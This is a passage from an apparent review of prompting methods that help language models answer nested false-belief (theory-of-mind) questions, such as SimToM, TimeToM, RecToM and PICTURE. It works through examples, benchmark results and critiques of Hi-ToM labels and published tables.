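6. Anna moves the keys to the tin.

Where does Ben think Anna thinks the keys are? The right answer is the drawer, because the keys were there when Anna left and Ben doesn't know she came back.

Filtering for Anna leaves steps 1, 2, 5 and 6, which put the keys in the tin. Anna does believe that, but Ben doesn't know she does. Filtering for Ben leaves steps 1 to 4, which put the keys in the basket. To reach the correct answer, the drawer, the model must still disregard step 3, which Anna missed. One round of filtering has turned a second-order question into a first-order false-belief question, the kind that models often got wrong. A second round, which removes from Ben's version whatever Anna missed, leaves only steps 1 and 2.

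On ToMi, SimToM filters the story to the perspective of the first person named in the question, here Ben. That may be one reason GPT-4 did slightly worse with SimToM than with chain of thought on second-order false-belief questions.

Models also fail to follow every layer of nested belief when given the unfiltered story. After reading 150 of GPT-4's step-by-step answers to Hi-ToM questions, He and colleagues found that it often skipped a layer and answered a lower-order question. When asked where Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is, it named the box where Jack himself had last seen it.

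### Intersecting what the characters perceived

*TimeToM* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to deal with both characters at once. The model first numbers the sentences of the story, then makes a separate list of the numbered events each character is aware of. For a first-order question, it removes the events where characters enter or leave from that character's list and answers from the rest.

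For a higher-order question, a further step called the belief solver finds the times that appear on every relevant character's list. In the story about the keys, this gives

$$T_{\text{Ben}} \cap T_{\text{Anna}} = \{1,2,3,4\} \cap \{1,2,5,6\} = \{1,2\}.$$

The question then becomes "Where does Anna think the keys are?", to be answered from steps 1 and 2 alone. The reasoning is that Ben can follow Anna's beliefs only while they are both there.

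The same operation works for longer chains. In Hou and colleagues' example, some celery starts in a basket, moves to a box at step 4 and ends up on a table at step 7. John sees everything, Bob misses the last two steps, and Alice misses steps 4 and 5. John and Bob both see steps 1 to 5, so John thinks that Bob thinks the celery is in the box. If Alice is added to the chain, the answer becomes the basket, because all three see only steps 1 to 3, even though Alice has seen the celery on the table.

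The model first answers from the outer character's list, then receives the solver's answer as feedback and gives a final answer. On ToMi's second-order questions, GPT-4 scored 79 percent with its first answers, 96 percent with the solver's and 95 percent with its final answers. GPT-3.5 scored 65, 69 and 72 percent. Hou and colleagues explain that a weaker model makes more mistakes in the lists, and intersecting two faulty lists compounds them, so it helps to let the model reject the solver's answer. On the same questions, GPT-4 scored about 76 percent with SimToM and 62 percent with chain of thought.

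However, the intersection is the same whichever character comes first, so the method uses the same events for what Ben thinks Anna thinks and for what Anna thinks Ben thinks. These beliefs can differ when someone watches in secret, like Sally at the window. She and Anne both perceive the move, so the intersection keeps it, and TimeToM should wrongly conclude that Anne thinks Sally thinks the ball is in the box. Tests on ToMi can't reveal this fault because its stories contain no secret observers.

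*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HopTrace, a method that records who perceived each event and who knew that they were perceiving it. When the researchers replaced these records with plain lists of perceivers, which don't show who knew about whom, average accuracy fell by 23.5 points on stories that include secret observers.

### Simulating one character after another

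*Decompose-ToM* (Sarangi, Elgarf and Salam, 2025) takes the other early approach, which is to filter the story again for each person in the chain. The model picks out the first name in the question, here Ben, and rewrites the question as if asking him, "Where does Anna think the keys are?" It then goes through the story one sentence at a time, using a running list of who is in which room to decide whether Ben knows about each one. The sentences he knows about become a new story.

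The model repeats the procedure for Anna, starting from Ben's version of the story instead of the original. The question is now "Where are the keys?", which doesn't mention anyone's beliefs, so the model answers it from what remains of the story.

On Hi-ToM, the method's advantage over other methods grew with the order of the question. With it, GPT-4o answered 76.7 percent of first-order questions correctly, 1.7 points more than with the best alternative among SimToM, chain of thought and direct answering. On fourth-order questions it scored 83.3 percent, a gain of 40 points. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gained 5.8 points on first-order questions and 44.2 on fourth-order questions, where it scored 87.5 percent.

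Both models did better on fourth-order questions than on first-order ones, which is surprising if nesting makes questions harder. Sarangi and colleagues suggest that higher-order questions leave less distracting text in the model's input, since every round shortens the story.

The two weaker models got worse instead. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 69.2 percent at first order to 55.0 at fourth, and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 65.6 to 51.3. Sarangi and colleagues found that errors compound from one round to the next. A sentence that the model wrongly deletes in Ben's round is also missing from Anna's. If that sentence described someone entering a room, the model may then delete everything that person saw there. Even if each round kept all the necessary sentences 90 percent of the time, all four rounds would succeed only 66 percent of the time.

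On FANToM's two-option belief questions, three of the four models scored within three points of their SimToM results when using repeated filtering. Repeated filtering helps less here because the questions go no further than second-order beliefs. The fourth model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gained 4.7 points over SimToM on short conversations and 8.6 on long ones.

### How RecToM builds one perspective from another

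Decompose-ToM leaves the model with a list of remaining sentences, and the model must infer from them what a character still believes. RecToM, introduced in *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, June 2026), instead records those beliefs as facts after every event.

The language model first translates each sentence into symbols and sorts the events into two kinds. A persistent event changes a fact about the world, such as where the keys are or who is in the kitchen, and the change lasts until another event reverses it. A transient event, such as a claim or a question, may change what someone believes but doesn't change the world.

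A program then works out the state of the world after each event. If $s_{t-1}$ is the set of facts that held before event *t*, the new state is

$$s_t = (s_{t-1} \setminus \Delta_t^-) \cup \Delta_t^+,$$

where $\Delta_t^-$ contains the facts that the event removes and $\Delta_t^+$ the facts that it adds. When Ben moves the keys, "the keys are in the drawer" goes out and "the keys are in the basket" comes in. For a transient event both sets are empty, so the state stays the same.

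The resulting sequence of states and events is the global perspective, which is enough to answer questions of fact. To build Ben's perspective from it, the model decides which states and events Ben could observe. RecToM deletes the events he missed and masks the states he missed, leaving them blank for the moment. It then fills in the blanks in order:

$$\hat{s}_t = \begin{cases} \bar{s}_t & \text{if Ben observed the state,} \\ f(\hat{s}_{t-1}, \bar{e}_t) & \text{if the state is blank.} \end{cases}$$

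Here $\bar{s}_t$ is the state as Ben saw it, and $\bar{e}_t$ is the event if he learned of it. The completion function *f* keeps his previous belief unless he learned of the event. Someone who leaves a room therefore still believes that everything is where it was when they left.

For a second-order question, RecToM repeats these steps for Anna, using Ben's perspective as the source. The table shows the result for the story about the keys, assuming that people perceive everything in the kitchen while they are there, notice themselves leaving, and then perceive nothing until they return. Each cell gives where the keys are and who is in the kitchen, with completed states in italics.

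| Event | Actual state | Ben's perspective | Anna's perspective, built from Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keys in drawer | Drawer; Anna, Ben | Drawer; Anna, Ben | Drawer; Anna, Ben |
| 2. Anna leaves | Drawer; Ben | Drawer; Ben | *Drawer; Ben* |
| 3. Ben moves keys | Basket; Ben | Basket; Ben | *Drawer; Ben* |
| 4. Ben leaves | Basket; nobody | *Basket; nobody* | *Drawer; Ben* |
| 5. Anna returns | Basket; Anna | *Basket; nobody* | *Drawer; Ben* |
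| 6. Anna moves keys | Tin; Anna | *Basket; nobody* | *Drawer; Ben* |

The model answers "Where are the keys?" from the last cell of the last column, and the answer is the drawer. The last cells of the other columns give the actual location and Ben's own belief.

In step 5, Anna is in the kitchen, but Ben's perspective has the kitchen empty. Anna's perspective is built from Ben's, so the Anna he imagines learns nothing new. Building one perspective from another should also handle the case where Sally watches from the window without Anne noticing. Anne's perspective doesn't include Sally watching, so the Sally in it misses the move.

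RecToM accounts for transient events during completion. Suppose a neighbour phones Ben after he has left and says the keys are in the safe. The call doesn't change the actual state, but Ben's state is blank, so RecToM carries forward "basket" and changes it to "safe" if he would believe the neighbour under the task's rules. If he were still in the kitchen, his state would not be blank, and he would keep believing what he could see.

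### What the KD45 proof establishes

Lei and colleagues prove that perspectives built in this way satisfy KD45, a standard logic of belief named after its four rules. Applied to Ben, the rules are:

- K: if he believes that one thing implies another, and believes the first, he believes the second.
- D: he never believes both a statement and its negation.
- 4: if he believes something, he believes that he believes it.
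- 5: if he doesn't believe something, he believes that he doesn't believe it.

In the proof, "Ben believes the keys are in the basket" is true if the keys are in the basket in Ben's perspective. K and D then follow from ordinary logic, because each perspective ends in a single state and any fact missing from that state counts as false. The other two rules hold because nothing changes when RecToM builds Ben's perspective from Ben's own perspective. Everything he missed has already been removed and every blank filled, so what Ben thinks Ben thinks is the same as what Ben thinks.

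RecToM gives each character consistent beliefs, and each character knows what it believes. The proof doesn't show that these are the beliefs the character would actually hold. A method that skipped the masking and gave every character the actual state of the world would also satisfy all four rules, since the world doesn't contradict itself and copying it twice is the same as copying it once. That method would make a reality error on every false-belief question.

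The accuracy of the beliefs depends on how well the language model translates the sentences into facts, decides what each character could observe, revises beliefs after a claim, and matches the question to the final state. The proof also assumes that building the same perspective twice gives the same result, but a language model may judge it differently each time.

### Results and ablations

Lei and colleagues tested RecToM on 400 Hi-ToM questions, 80 at each order from zero to four, and on 324 two-option belief questions from FANToM. The table gives accuracy in percent for the full method and for a version without symbolic states. The version without symbolic states still builds one perspective from another, but each perspective is a list of the events the character observed.

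| Model | Hi-ToM | Hi-ToM without states | FANToM | FANToM without states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.0 | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98.5 | 94.3 | 91.4 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 93.5 | 89.8 | 87.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.5 | 88.3 | 86.1 | 80.9 |

RecToM's accuracy on Hi-ToM hardly depended on the order of the question. Gemini-3-Flash got two of the 80 questions wrong at each of the second, third and fourth orders, and Gemma-4 got two wrong at the fourth. Reducing how much the models reasoned before answering did not change GPT-5.4's score and lowered Gemini's only to 97.25 percent.

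Removing the states lowered scores by 4 to 11 points on Hi-ToM and by 2 to 5 on FANToM. Without them, the model must infer from a list of events who is still in the room and what each person still believes, and an error in one perspective carries over into the next. The version without states beat the best rival method on Hi-ToM by only 2 to 4.5 points, so writing out the states seems to matter at least as much as the recursion.

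Whether a program or the model updates those facts matters much less. When Lei and colleagues had the language model apply the update formula itself, no score fell by more than 1.5 points.

### Who supplies the rules

One objection to these results is that the model doesn't have to work out who can observe what, because the task description provides the rules. RecToM's prompts include instructions based on assumptions like those attached to Hi-ToM's stories. Under these rules, people observe the state of any room they are in. Only the speaker and the listener hear a private remark, everyone hears a public claim, and everyone knows whenever someone enters or leaves.

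The answer can depend on which of these rules is used. In the story about the keys, Ben doesn't know that Anna came back. Under the rule that everybody knows about entries and exits, his perspective at step 5 would still include Anna in the kitchen and the keys in the basket. RecToM's answer would be that Ben thinks Anna thinks the keys are in the basket. That would be sensible if Ben knew she was back, but he doesn't, so it is wrong. The method includes no way to choose between the two rules.

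The other methods rely on similar help. Hou and colleagues' prompt lists "commonsense rules" under which anyone in a room is aware of everything that happens there. Sarangi and colleagues even tell the model to assume that a character knows about an event when it is unclear whether they do.

Supplying the rules limits what a score of 100 percent on Hi-ToM can show. RecToM applies stated rules almost perfectly through four layers of belief, but the score gives little idea of how well it would judge from the text who noticed what. Supplying the rules isn't unfair in itself, since many of Hi-ToM's questions would have no definite answer without them, and a simple prompt can include the same list. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the method for controlled tests whose descriptions specify these rules, and that open-ended settings may need more.

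### People who hear only the end of a conversation

The model has to make more of that judgement itself in FANToM's conversations. Lei and colleagues report that it sometimes treats someone who joins near the end of a discussion as having heard all of it. It may also assume that a latecomer knows about earlier remarks because later ones cover the same subject.

In one example conversation, Gabriela tells Mia that she loves grilling, especially salmon. Emily then joins them and asks what they were discussing, and Gabriela says they were talking about their favourite cooking methods and recipes. The three go on to discuss Thai green curry. Emily has heard nothing about grilling or salmon, so she can't know Gabriela's favourite method, but a model could easily assume that she does because she was told the topic.

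If the model wrongly infers that Emily heard about the salmon, RecToM records the mistake in Emily's state, and no later step corrects it. The same thing happened in a BigToM story about Leonardo, who sees that a tree has sturdy branches. The story explicitly states that he doesn't notice when one snaps off, but the model marked the event as observable and changed his belief.

The model can still answer incorrectly after RecToM has correctly identified what a character perceived. In another FANToM conversation, Victor leaves to collect a parcel and later returns, and the question is who he believes joined the conversation later. RecToM correctly recorded Victor's return and excluded what he missed, but the model failed to connect "joined the conversation later" with his return and gave the wrong answer.

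### RecToM in an independent test

You et al. reran RecToM and TimeToM with four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. On Hi-ToM, RecToM scored between 61.3 and 79.8 percent, well below the near-perfect results of Lei et al. Gemini-3-Flash, which both teams used, scored 98.5 percent in Lei et al.'s test and 67.5 percent in the rerun.

Part of the gap comes from Hi-ToM itself. Each of its 600 questions appears twice, once with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and once without, and You and colleagues found that the two copies have different answer labels for 138 questions. Even a flawless method could therefore score at most 88.5 percent across both copies. The conflicts affect 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions, so if Lei and colleagues' 80 fourth-order questions were all different, at least 15 of them had conflicting labels. RecToM could then get a perfect score only if, for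 each of those questions, they used a copy whose label matched its answer. Lei and colleagues don't explain how they chose their questions.

Differences in the test conditions must also have mattered, because Gemini-3-Flash scored about 22 points lower with chain of thought too. You and colleagues adapted the prompts for both older methods and were comparing those methods with HopTrace, so the results may understate how well either one can perform.

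Their analysis also suggests that Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions are easier than they look. They define a question's effective order as the number of different events that determine the beliefs in the chain. In the story about the keys, Ben's own belief depends on step 3 and his belief about Anna's belief depends on step 1, so the effective order is two. If Anna had stayed to watch Ben move the keys and the story had ended there, both beliefs would depend on the same event, and the effective order would be one even though the question still mentions two minds.

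Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of four, and 89 have an effective order of one or two. For 85 percent of the 120, the right answer is also the object's actual location or the answer to a shorter version of the question. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a method can distinguish four points of view.

In HopToM, a benchmark by You et al., every belief along the chain depends on a different event. Its stories include people who are in the room but not paying attention, people who watch in secret, and people who misread what they see. The table shows the four models' average accuracy, in percent, on 500 HopToM questions.

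| Method | First-order | Fourth-order | Fifth-order | All five orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 90.3 | 39.3 | 34.8 | 55.2 |
| TimeToM | 72.5 | 48.3 | 42.5 | 55.3 |
| RecToM | 74.5 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 54.9 |

Overall, the three methods were practically tied. TimeToM and RecToM helped with the most deeply nested questions, by 6 to 9 points, but lost 16 to 18 points on first-order questions, which require establishing only what one person perceived and believed. Rules based on who is in the room are unreliable for this when people can be inattentive or mistaken.

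HopTrace averaged 76.6 percent on the same questions. It also uses a language model to read the story, but a program then works through the chain of beliefs. When You and colleagues replaced the model's records of who perceived what with correct ones, accuracy on a set of 90 questions rose from 73.1 to 100 percent, so all the mistakes on those questions came from the model's reading of the story.

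## Keeping unseen events in view and stating who does not know them

SimToM, PercepToM and most of their successors hide the events that a character missed. PICTURE, a method Jeon and Lee proposed in August 2026, instead keeps every event and has the model state which ones the character doesn't know about.

Jeon and Lee argue against filtering because its strict output formats may make models reason worse. They count EnigmaToM's graphs and SimToM's subset of the story's sentences as strict formats, as well as PercepToM's JSON, and say a model should describe a character's perspective in its own words. The drawback is that the misleading event is still in the model's input when it answers, as it was when Jung and colleagues' models did so badly on labelled stories.

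### Marking each missed event

Jeon and Lee tested whether models can cope with that in a preliminary experiment on ToMi, using the correct perceiver labels that Jung and colleagues had made. Before each event that the character had missed, they added the character's name and "does not know that". In the story about the boots, this would give "Lucas does not know that Ella moved the boots to the pantry." Accuracy on false-belief questions rose substantially, and accuracy on true-belief questions did not fall for any model.

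Jung and colleagues' JSON labels contained the same information but barely helped. A label lists only who saw the move, so the model has to infer from the absence of Lucas's name that he doesn't know about it. The added phrase states this directly. Since the unseen event was present in both tests, this suggests that the models struggled with the labelled stories largely because they had trouble using the labels.

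The test doesn't show that the models reasoned about beliefs. ToMi's stories have two containers, and the marked sentence names the one that is the wrong answer, so a model could succeed by avoiding whatever follows "does not know that". The true-belief questions can't rule this out, because the character saw the move in those stories and so the sentence isn't marked. A harder test would move the boots twice, once in front of Lucas and once after he had left, so that avoiding the last container would still leave two to choose from.

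### The prompt and the radish

In PICTURE, the model produces these statements itself. The first prompt contains the story, the question, the line "What events does and does not Liam know about?" and an instruction to think step by step. For ToMi and FANToM, it also includes rules about rooms like those in SimToM's prompt. The second prompt contains the model's reasoning, the line "You are Liam" and the question again, and the model picks an option.

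The second prompt leaves out the original story, just as SimToM's does. The unseen events remain in view only because the reasoning mentions them.

The table compares GPT-3.5's filtered version of the story about Liam and the radish with its reasoning under PICTURE.

| Event | SimToM's filtered story | PICTURE's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Liam enters the front yard. | Kept | Liam knows |
| 2. Jackson enters the front yard. | Deleted | Liam knows |
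| 3. Owen enters the front yard. | Deleted | Liam knows |
| 4. The radish is in the crate. | Deleted | Liam knows |
| 5. Liam leaves the front yard. | Kept | From here on, Liam knows nothing that happens there |
| 6. Owen moves the radish to the bottle. | Deleted | Liam does not know |

The model had to guess with SimToM, but with PICTURE it inferred that Liam last knew the radish was in the crate, and it answered correctly.

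Free text also lets the model correct itself. In the story about the baker Amaury, GPT-3.5 first wrote that he was aware of his assistant swapping the jars. It then cited the story's statement that he did not notice, and concluded that he was unaware of the swap. Jeon and Lee present this as correct perspective-taking, though it looks more like a mistake that the model then corrected. A model that may output only the filtered story cannot do this.

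Unlike the others, PICTURE's BigToM prompt states that if the story describes the character as unaware of some events, the character knows only the rest. Wilf and colleagues had told the model to cut everything from the unexpected change onwards, which would have removed the cinnamon from the latte story. PICTURE's wording should avoid that problem, but it was still written for one benchmark.

Jeon and Lee also checked PICTURE on the 50 ToMi questions they used to check SimToM's filtering. With PICTURE, GPT-3.5 treated an event unknown to the character as known in 2 percent of the questions, compared with 18 percent with SimToM. It treated a known event as unknown in 6 percent, compared with 30 percent with SimToM. In all 50 cases, GPT-3.5 with PICTURE stated something that the character did not know.

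The drop in mistakes is much larger than the gain in correct answers, which was only 2.5 points across all of ToMi's false-belief questions. Some of SimToM's mistakes had not led to wrong answers, and a model can still answer wrongly after describing a character's knowledge correctly.

### Results on false beliefs

The main experiment covered four models and three benchmarks. The table gives false-belief scores in percent for three of the models. Each question counts separately, including on FANToM.

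| Model | Benchmark | Chain of thought | SimToM | PercepToM | PICTURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | BigToM | 90.2 | 91.5 | 87.5 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4o | ToMi | 83.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o | FANToM | 76.8 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 91.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | BigToM | 56.1 | 70.4 | 45.7 | 86.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | ToMi | 55.3 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | FANToM | 49.1 | 27.0 | 25.3 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | BigToM | 52.2 | 61.8 | 45.2 | 67.8 |
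| Llama 2 13B | ToMi | 31.9 | 50.6 | 51.2 | 64.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | FANToM | 43.4 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 47.7 |

PICTURE had the highest score for every model on every benchmark. Its average lead was 7.3 points over whichever rival scored highest in each case, and about 11 points over SimToM alone. Its smallest lead was 1.4 points, for GPT-4o on ToMi, over Plan-and-Solve, a general method that has the model write a plan before carrying it out.

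The paper lists GPT-3.5's score on BigToM's false-belief questions as 86.0 in the main results and 88.6 in an appendix that breaks results down by question type. The figures here come from the main results.

Jeon and Lee also tested three newer small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B. PICTURE again came first in all nine comparisons, by an average of 5.5 points. But on FANToM it led by only about two points with each model, compared with an average of nine points for the four older models.

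The gains were largest on questions that depend on what someone missed. On OpenToM, a benchmark of longer stories, GPT-3.5 scored 85.4 with PICTURE on one kind of first-order question about an object's location, while the best rival scored 63.3. These are F1 scores, which penalise both missed and mistaken answers. The lead was under three points on OpenToM's questions about characters' attitudes, which often assume that the character saw everything, and about two points on questions about intentions, desires and non-literal speech from ToMBench, another test collection. If PICTURE only made the model reason more, the gains would probably be more even. Rules about rooms can't explain the OpenToM result, because PICTURE's prompt for that benchmark contained none.

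Rewording the question about the character's knowledge made little difference, with six versions scoring between 82.3 and 83.5 percent on ToMi's false-belief questions with GPT-3.5. Replacing the question with "It's a beautiful day" cut the score to 57.8 percent. But that prompt presumably still contained the rules and the instruction to think step by step, and chain of thought with similar rules scored 78.8 percent elsewhere in the paper, so the contrast probably overstates how much the question contributes.

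### What happens when the filter comes back

Two ablations on GPT-3.5 test whether PICTURE's advantage comes from leaving events in view. The first combines SimToM with chain of thought, as described earlier. In the second, the model describes the character's perspective as in PICTURE, deletes everything except the events the character knows about, and answers from what is left. The scores are for false beliefs, in percent.

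| Version | BigToM | ToMi | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimToM with chain of thought | 74.2 | 81.5 | 52.8 |
| PICTURE with filtering added | 81.2 | 81.9 | 34.6 |
| PICTURE | 86.0 | 83.5 | 58.1 |

Reasoning after filtering closes much of the gap on FANToM but leaves a 12-point gap on BigToM. Adding a filter to PICTURE lowers its score by less than two points on ToMi, nearly five on BigToM, and 23.5 on FANToM, where the filtered method scores well below ordinary chain of thought.

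Jeon and Lee conclude that filtering damages perspective-taking even when the model has first reasoned freely. FANToM's answer options suggest another reason for the damage. In one conversation, Richard leaves to receive a delivery, and while he is gone Elena tells Kobe about her biggest challenge as a parent. One option describes that challenge in detail as Richard's belief, and in the other he is unaware of it. PICTURE's reasoning includes the statement that Richard does not know about the challenge, which matches the correct option almost word for word. A filter would remove that statement along with Elena's remark, leaving the model with a detailed option that nothing in the remaining conversation contradicts.

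The filtered version also seems to lose the step-by-step reasoning before its final answer, and that reasoning had nearly doubled SimToM's score on these conversations. Letting the model reason both before and after filtering would be a fairer test, but neither ablation does this.

### Are strict formats to blame?

The FANToM result fits poorly with the argument about formats. For that argument, Jeon and Lee rely mainly on *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested models including GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. In one condition, the model answered in ordinary language and then converted the answer to a fixed format, and it performed almost as well as with free text. Jeon and Lee liken their filtered version of PICTURE to that condition, but it lost 23.5 points on FANToM. Deleting the information probably did more harm there than formatting it.

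Tam and colleagues found large losses when models had to reason inside a strict format. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 scored 76.0 percent in free text, 74.7 percent when it could use JSON of any shape, and 49.3 percent when the JSON had to follow a set layout. Field order was part of the problem. In one task, GPT-3.5's strict JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer.

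However, strict JSON was competitive on classification tasks and sometimes improved scores. Listing who perceived a sentence is arguably closer to classification than to mathematics. SimToM doesn't use JSON, but it bans explanations, as PercepToM does, and that ban may matter more than the format.

Having to use a format such as JSON seems to hurt stronger models less. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that all six open-weight models they tested did worse on average under this requirement. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, did no worse on average when the prompt only requested the format.

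*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports less reassuring results for Haiku 4.5. On hard competition mathematics, its accuracy fell from 88.7 to 52.5 percent when it had to fill in a long JSON form, largely because its answers ran into the length limit. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent with or without the form. In both papers, the models that lost accuracy recovered most of it when they reasoned first and formatted their answers afterwards. A short story about a radish uses much less of a strong model's capacity than a competition problem does, so the format argument applies best to weaker models like those that Jeon and Lee mostly tested.

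### More elaborate filters

Jeon and Lee also compared PICTURE with three later methods that hide events, again using GPT-3.5. These are the false-belief scores, in percent:

| Method | BigToM | ToMi | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompose-ToM | 71.3 | 66.3 | 51.2 |
| EnigmaToM | 77.5 | 71.4 | 55.5 |
| Agentic-ToM | 76.7 | 72.6 | 64.5 |
| PICTURE | 86.0 | 83.5 | 58.1 |

Agentic-ToM, which lets the model choose when to call perspective-taking tools, scored highest on FANToM, with a lead of 6.4 points. The lead grew to about ten points when the comparison included FANToM's true-belief questions. PICTURE scored highest on the other two benchmarks and needs only two prompts, while its rivals need external tools or repeated steps.

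GPT-3.5 is a poor model for judging these methods, though. All three scored lower on ToMi than plain SimToM, and Sarangi and colleagues had already found that errors in Decompose-ToM accumulate across rounds with weaker models. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how PICTURE would do against the same methods on a model that can follow their steps reliably.

### One character at a time

PICTURE covers only what a single character knows, so it can fail when a question involves two characters. In one ToMi story, Lucas leaves a crawlspace, and Logan then moves the broccoli from a drawer to a bucket. The question is where Logan thinks Lucas will look for it. GPT-3.5 correctly listed what Logan knew and didn't know, but it didn't account for what Lucas knew and answered with the bucket. The right answer is the drawer, because Logan knows that Lucas left before the broccoli was moved.

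With PICTURE, GPT-4o scored 95.8 percent on ToMi's first-order questions and 83.8 percent on its second-order ones, and GPT-3.5 scored 78.5 and 65.7 percent. These averages cover true and false beliefs. On Hi-ToM, GPT-3.5 scored 36.5 percent at third order and 32.7 percent at fourth, about what guessing among three containers would give. PICTURE still did better than the other methods in the main comparison on all of these questions. Nested beliefs are a weakness of PICTURE, though a smaller one than for SimToM and PercepToM.

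With GPT-4o on FANToM, for example, the filtering methods did better on first-order questions, where PercepToM scored 91.0 percent and SimToM 90.5, against 85.1 for PICTURE. On second-order questions, PICTURE scored 90.3 percent, while PercepToM scored 75.0 and SimToM 69.1. PICTURE's overall lead over the filters on FANToM comes entirely from these second-order questions, which a filter for one character suits least. Chain of thought, which also keeps the whole conversation, scored 87.1 percent on them.

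Jeon and Lee read 50 of GPT-3.5's wrong answers on ToMi, half of them to false-belief questions. In 80 percent, the model had misdescribed what the character knew, for instance by confusing the order of a move and an exit. In the rest, it had skipped a necessary step. They acknowledge that PICTURE depends on correct statements of what characters don't know, and that their evidence that these statements are correct comes from a small sample checked by hand. The strongest model they tested was GPT-4o, released in 2024, so their results don't establish whether newer frontier models need the extra question.

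### Two other ways to track beliefs in the full story

Discrete World Models, an earlier method than PICTURE, also leaves unseen events in the prompt. Huang, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models*. The model receives the story in chunks and, after each one, writes a short description of what each character knows about the surroundings and the other characters. It then answers the question with the full story and all its descriptions in the prompt.

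In one example, Isabella moves some pajamas from a bottle to a drawer while Benjamin is in the room. Both leave, and Benjamin comes back. When prompted with chain of thought, GPT-4 wrongly said that Benjamin had missed the move and would expect Isabella to look in the bottle. When prompted with Discrete World Models, it said that he knew about the move and answered correctly. It also noted that he "doesn't know that Isabella exited the workshop", although the prompt had asked only what each character knew. Models sometimes state what a character doesn't know without being told to, and PICTURE makes them do it consistently.

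Huang and colleagues report that the method scored at best 57.9 percent on FANToM, against 40.3 for chain of thought, and that both scored about 63 percent on ToMi. When Xu and colleagues tested the method on ToMi, it did worse than direct answering with six of seven models. Someone must also decide where to split the story. Huang and colleagues tried one to five chunks, and three worked best for GPT-3.5 on both benchmarks. When they let a model choose, it split after every sentence, and its descriptions became noisier and less accurate.

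Thought-tracing, from Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, keeps several guesses about a character's thoughts and revises them as the story goes on. The model first separates the character's actions from everything else, and notes what the character perceived at each step. It then writes four hypotheses about what the character is thinking. After each action $a_t$, hypothesis $h_t^{(i)}$ receives the weight

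$$w_t^{(i)} = p(a_t \mid h_t^{(i)}, \text{story so far}),$$

which is the model's estimate of how likely that action would be if the hypothesis were true. The model chooses from six ratings, ranging from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and the program rescales the weights to add up to one. If a few hypotheses come to dominate, the program draws a new set in proportion to the weights. Finally, the model summarises the hypotheses for each step, and the question-answering prompt includes these summaries with the original text.

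On Sclar and colleagues' paraphrased version of ToMi, thought-tracing raised GPT-4o's false-belief score from 38.5 to 84.5 percent, compared with 76.0 for chain of thought. But it lowered the model's true-belief score from 80.5 to 67.5. With Llama 3.3 70B, thought-tracing alone scored 62.0 percent on false beliefs and chain of thought alone scored 66.5, but the two together reached 87.5.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the notes on perception. Without them, GPT-4o's average score on the paraphrased stories fell by 16.2 points, and its strict all-questions score on FANToM fell by 17.0. Giving every hypothesis the same weight lowered the first score by only 4.2 points and did not lower the second. In such stories, the model may learn little about beliefs from the actions beyond what it can already infer from who saw what.

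## True-belief errors and the effect of rules in the prompt

A filter tends to cause wrong answers to false-belief questions when it keeps an event the character missed, and it causes wrong answers to true-belief questions when it deletes an event the character saw. A method can therefore raise its false-belief score by assuming more often that the character did not see an event, and only the true-belief score will show the errors this causes.

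As an extreme case, imagine a program that ignores the story and names the object's old location with probability *p*. It gets a share *p* of the false-belief questions right and 1 − *p* of the true-belief questions. The mean of the two scores, called balanced accuracy, is the same whatever *p* is:

$$\frac{p + (1-p)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

### Balanced accuracy on ToMi

According to Jeon and Lee's appendix, GPT-3.5 scored 64.6 percent on ToMi's false-belief questions and 69.8 percent on its true-belief questions when it answered directly, a mean of 67.2. With SimToM, where the model filters the story before answering, it scored 81.0 percent on false-belief questions and 51.0 percent on true-belief questions, a mean of 66.0. On these figures, SimToM reduced false-belief errors but increased true-belief errors, so GPT-3.5 did no better overall.

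However, the true-belief score of 69.8 percent is almost certainly a mistake. The same row lists 64.2 percent for first-order questions and 57.7 for second-order ones. Each group is half false-belief and half true-belief questions, so the mean over all belief questions must be about 61. Since the false-belief score is 64.6, the true-belief score must be about 57.3. The row's overall score implies the same number, and Wilf and colleagues found 54.25 percent in the original experiment.

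Several other true-belief scores in the table have the same problem. The version below recomputes them from the first- and second-order columns.

| Model | Method | False belief | True belief, published | True belief, recomputed | Mean, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Direct answer | 64.6 | 69.8 | 57.3 | 61.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Chain of thought | 55.3 | 77.5 | 58.9 | 57.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | PercepToM | 79.7 | 62.7 | 46.8 | 63.3 |
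| GPT-3.5 | SimToM | 81.0 | 51.0 | 50.7 | 65.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | PICTURE | 83.5 | 71.9 | 60.7 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | Direct answer | 80.2 | 64.2 | 56.4 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o | Chain of thought | 83.3 | 70.5 | 63.9 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o | PercepToM | 88.1 | 66.3 | 52.8 | 70.5 |
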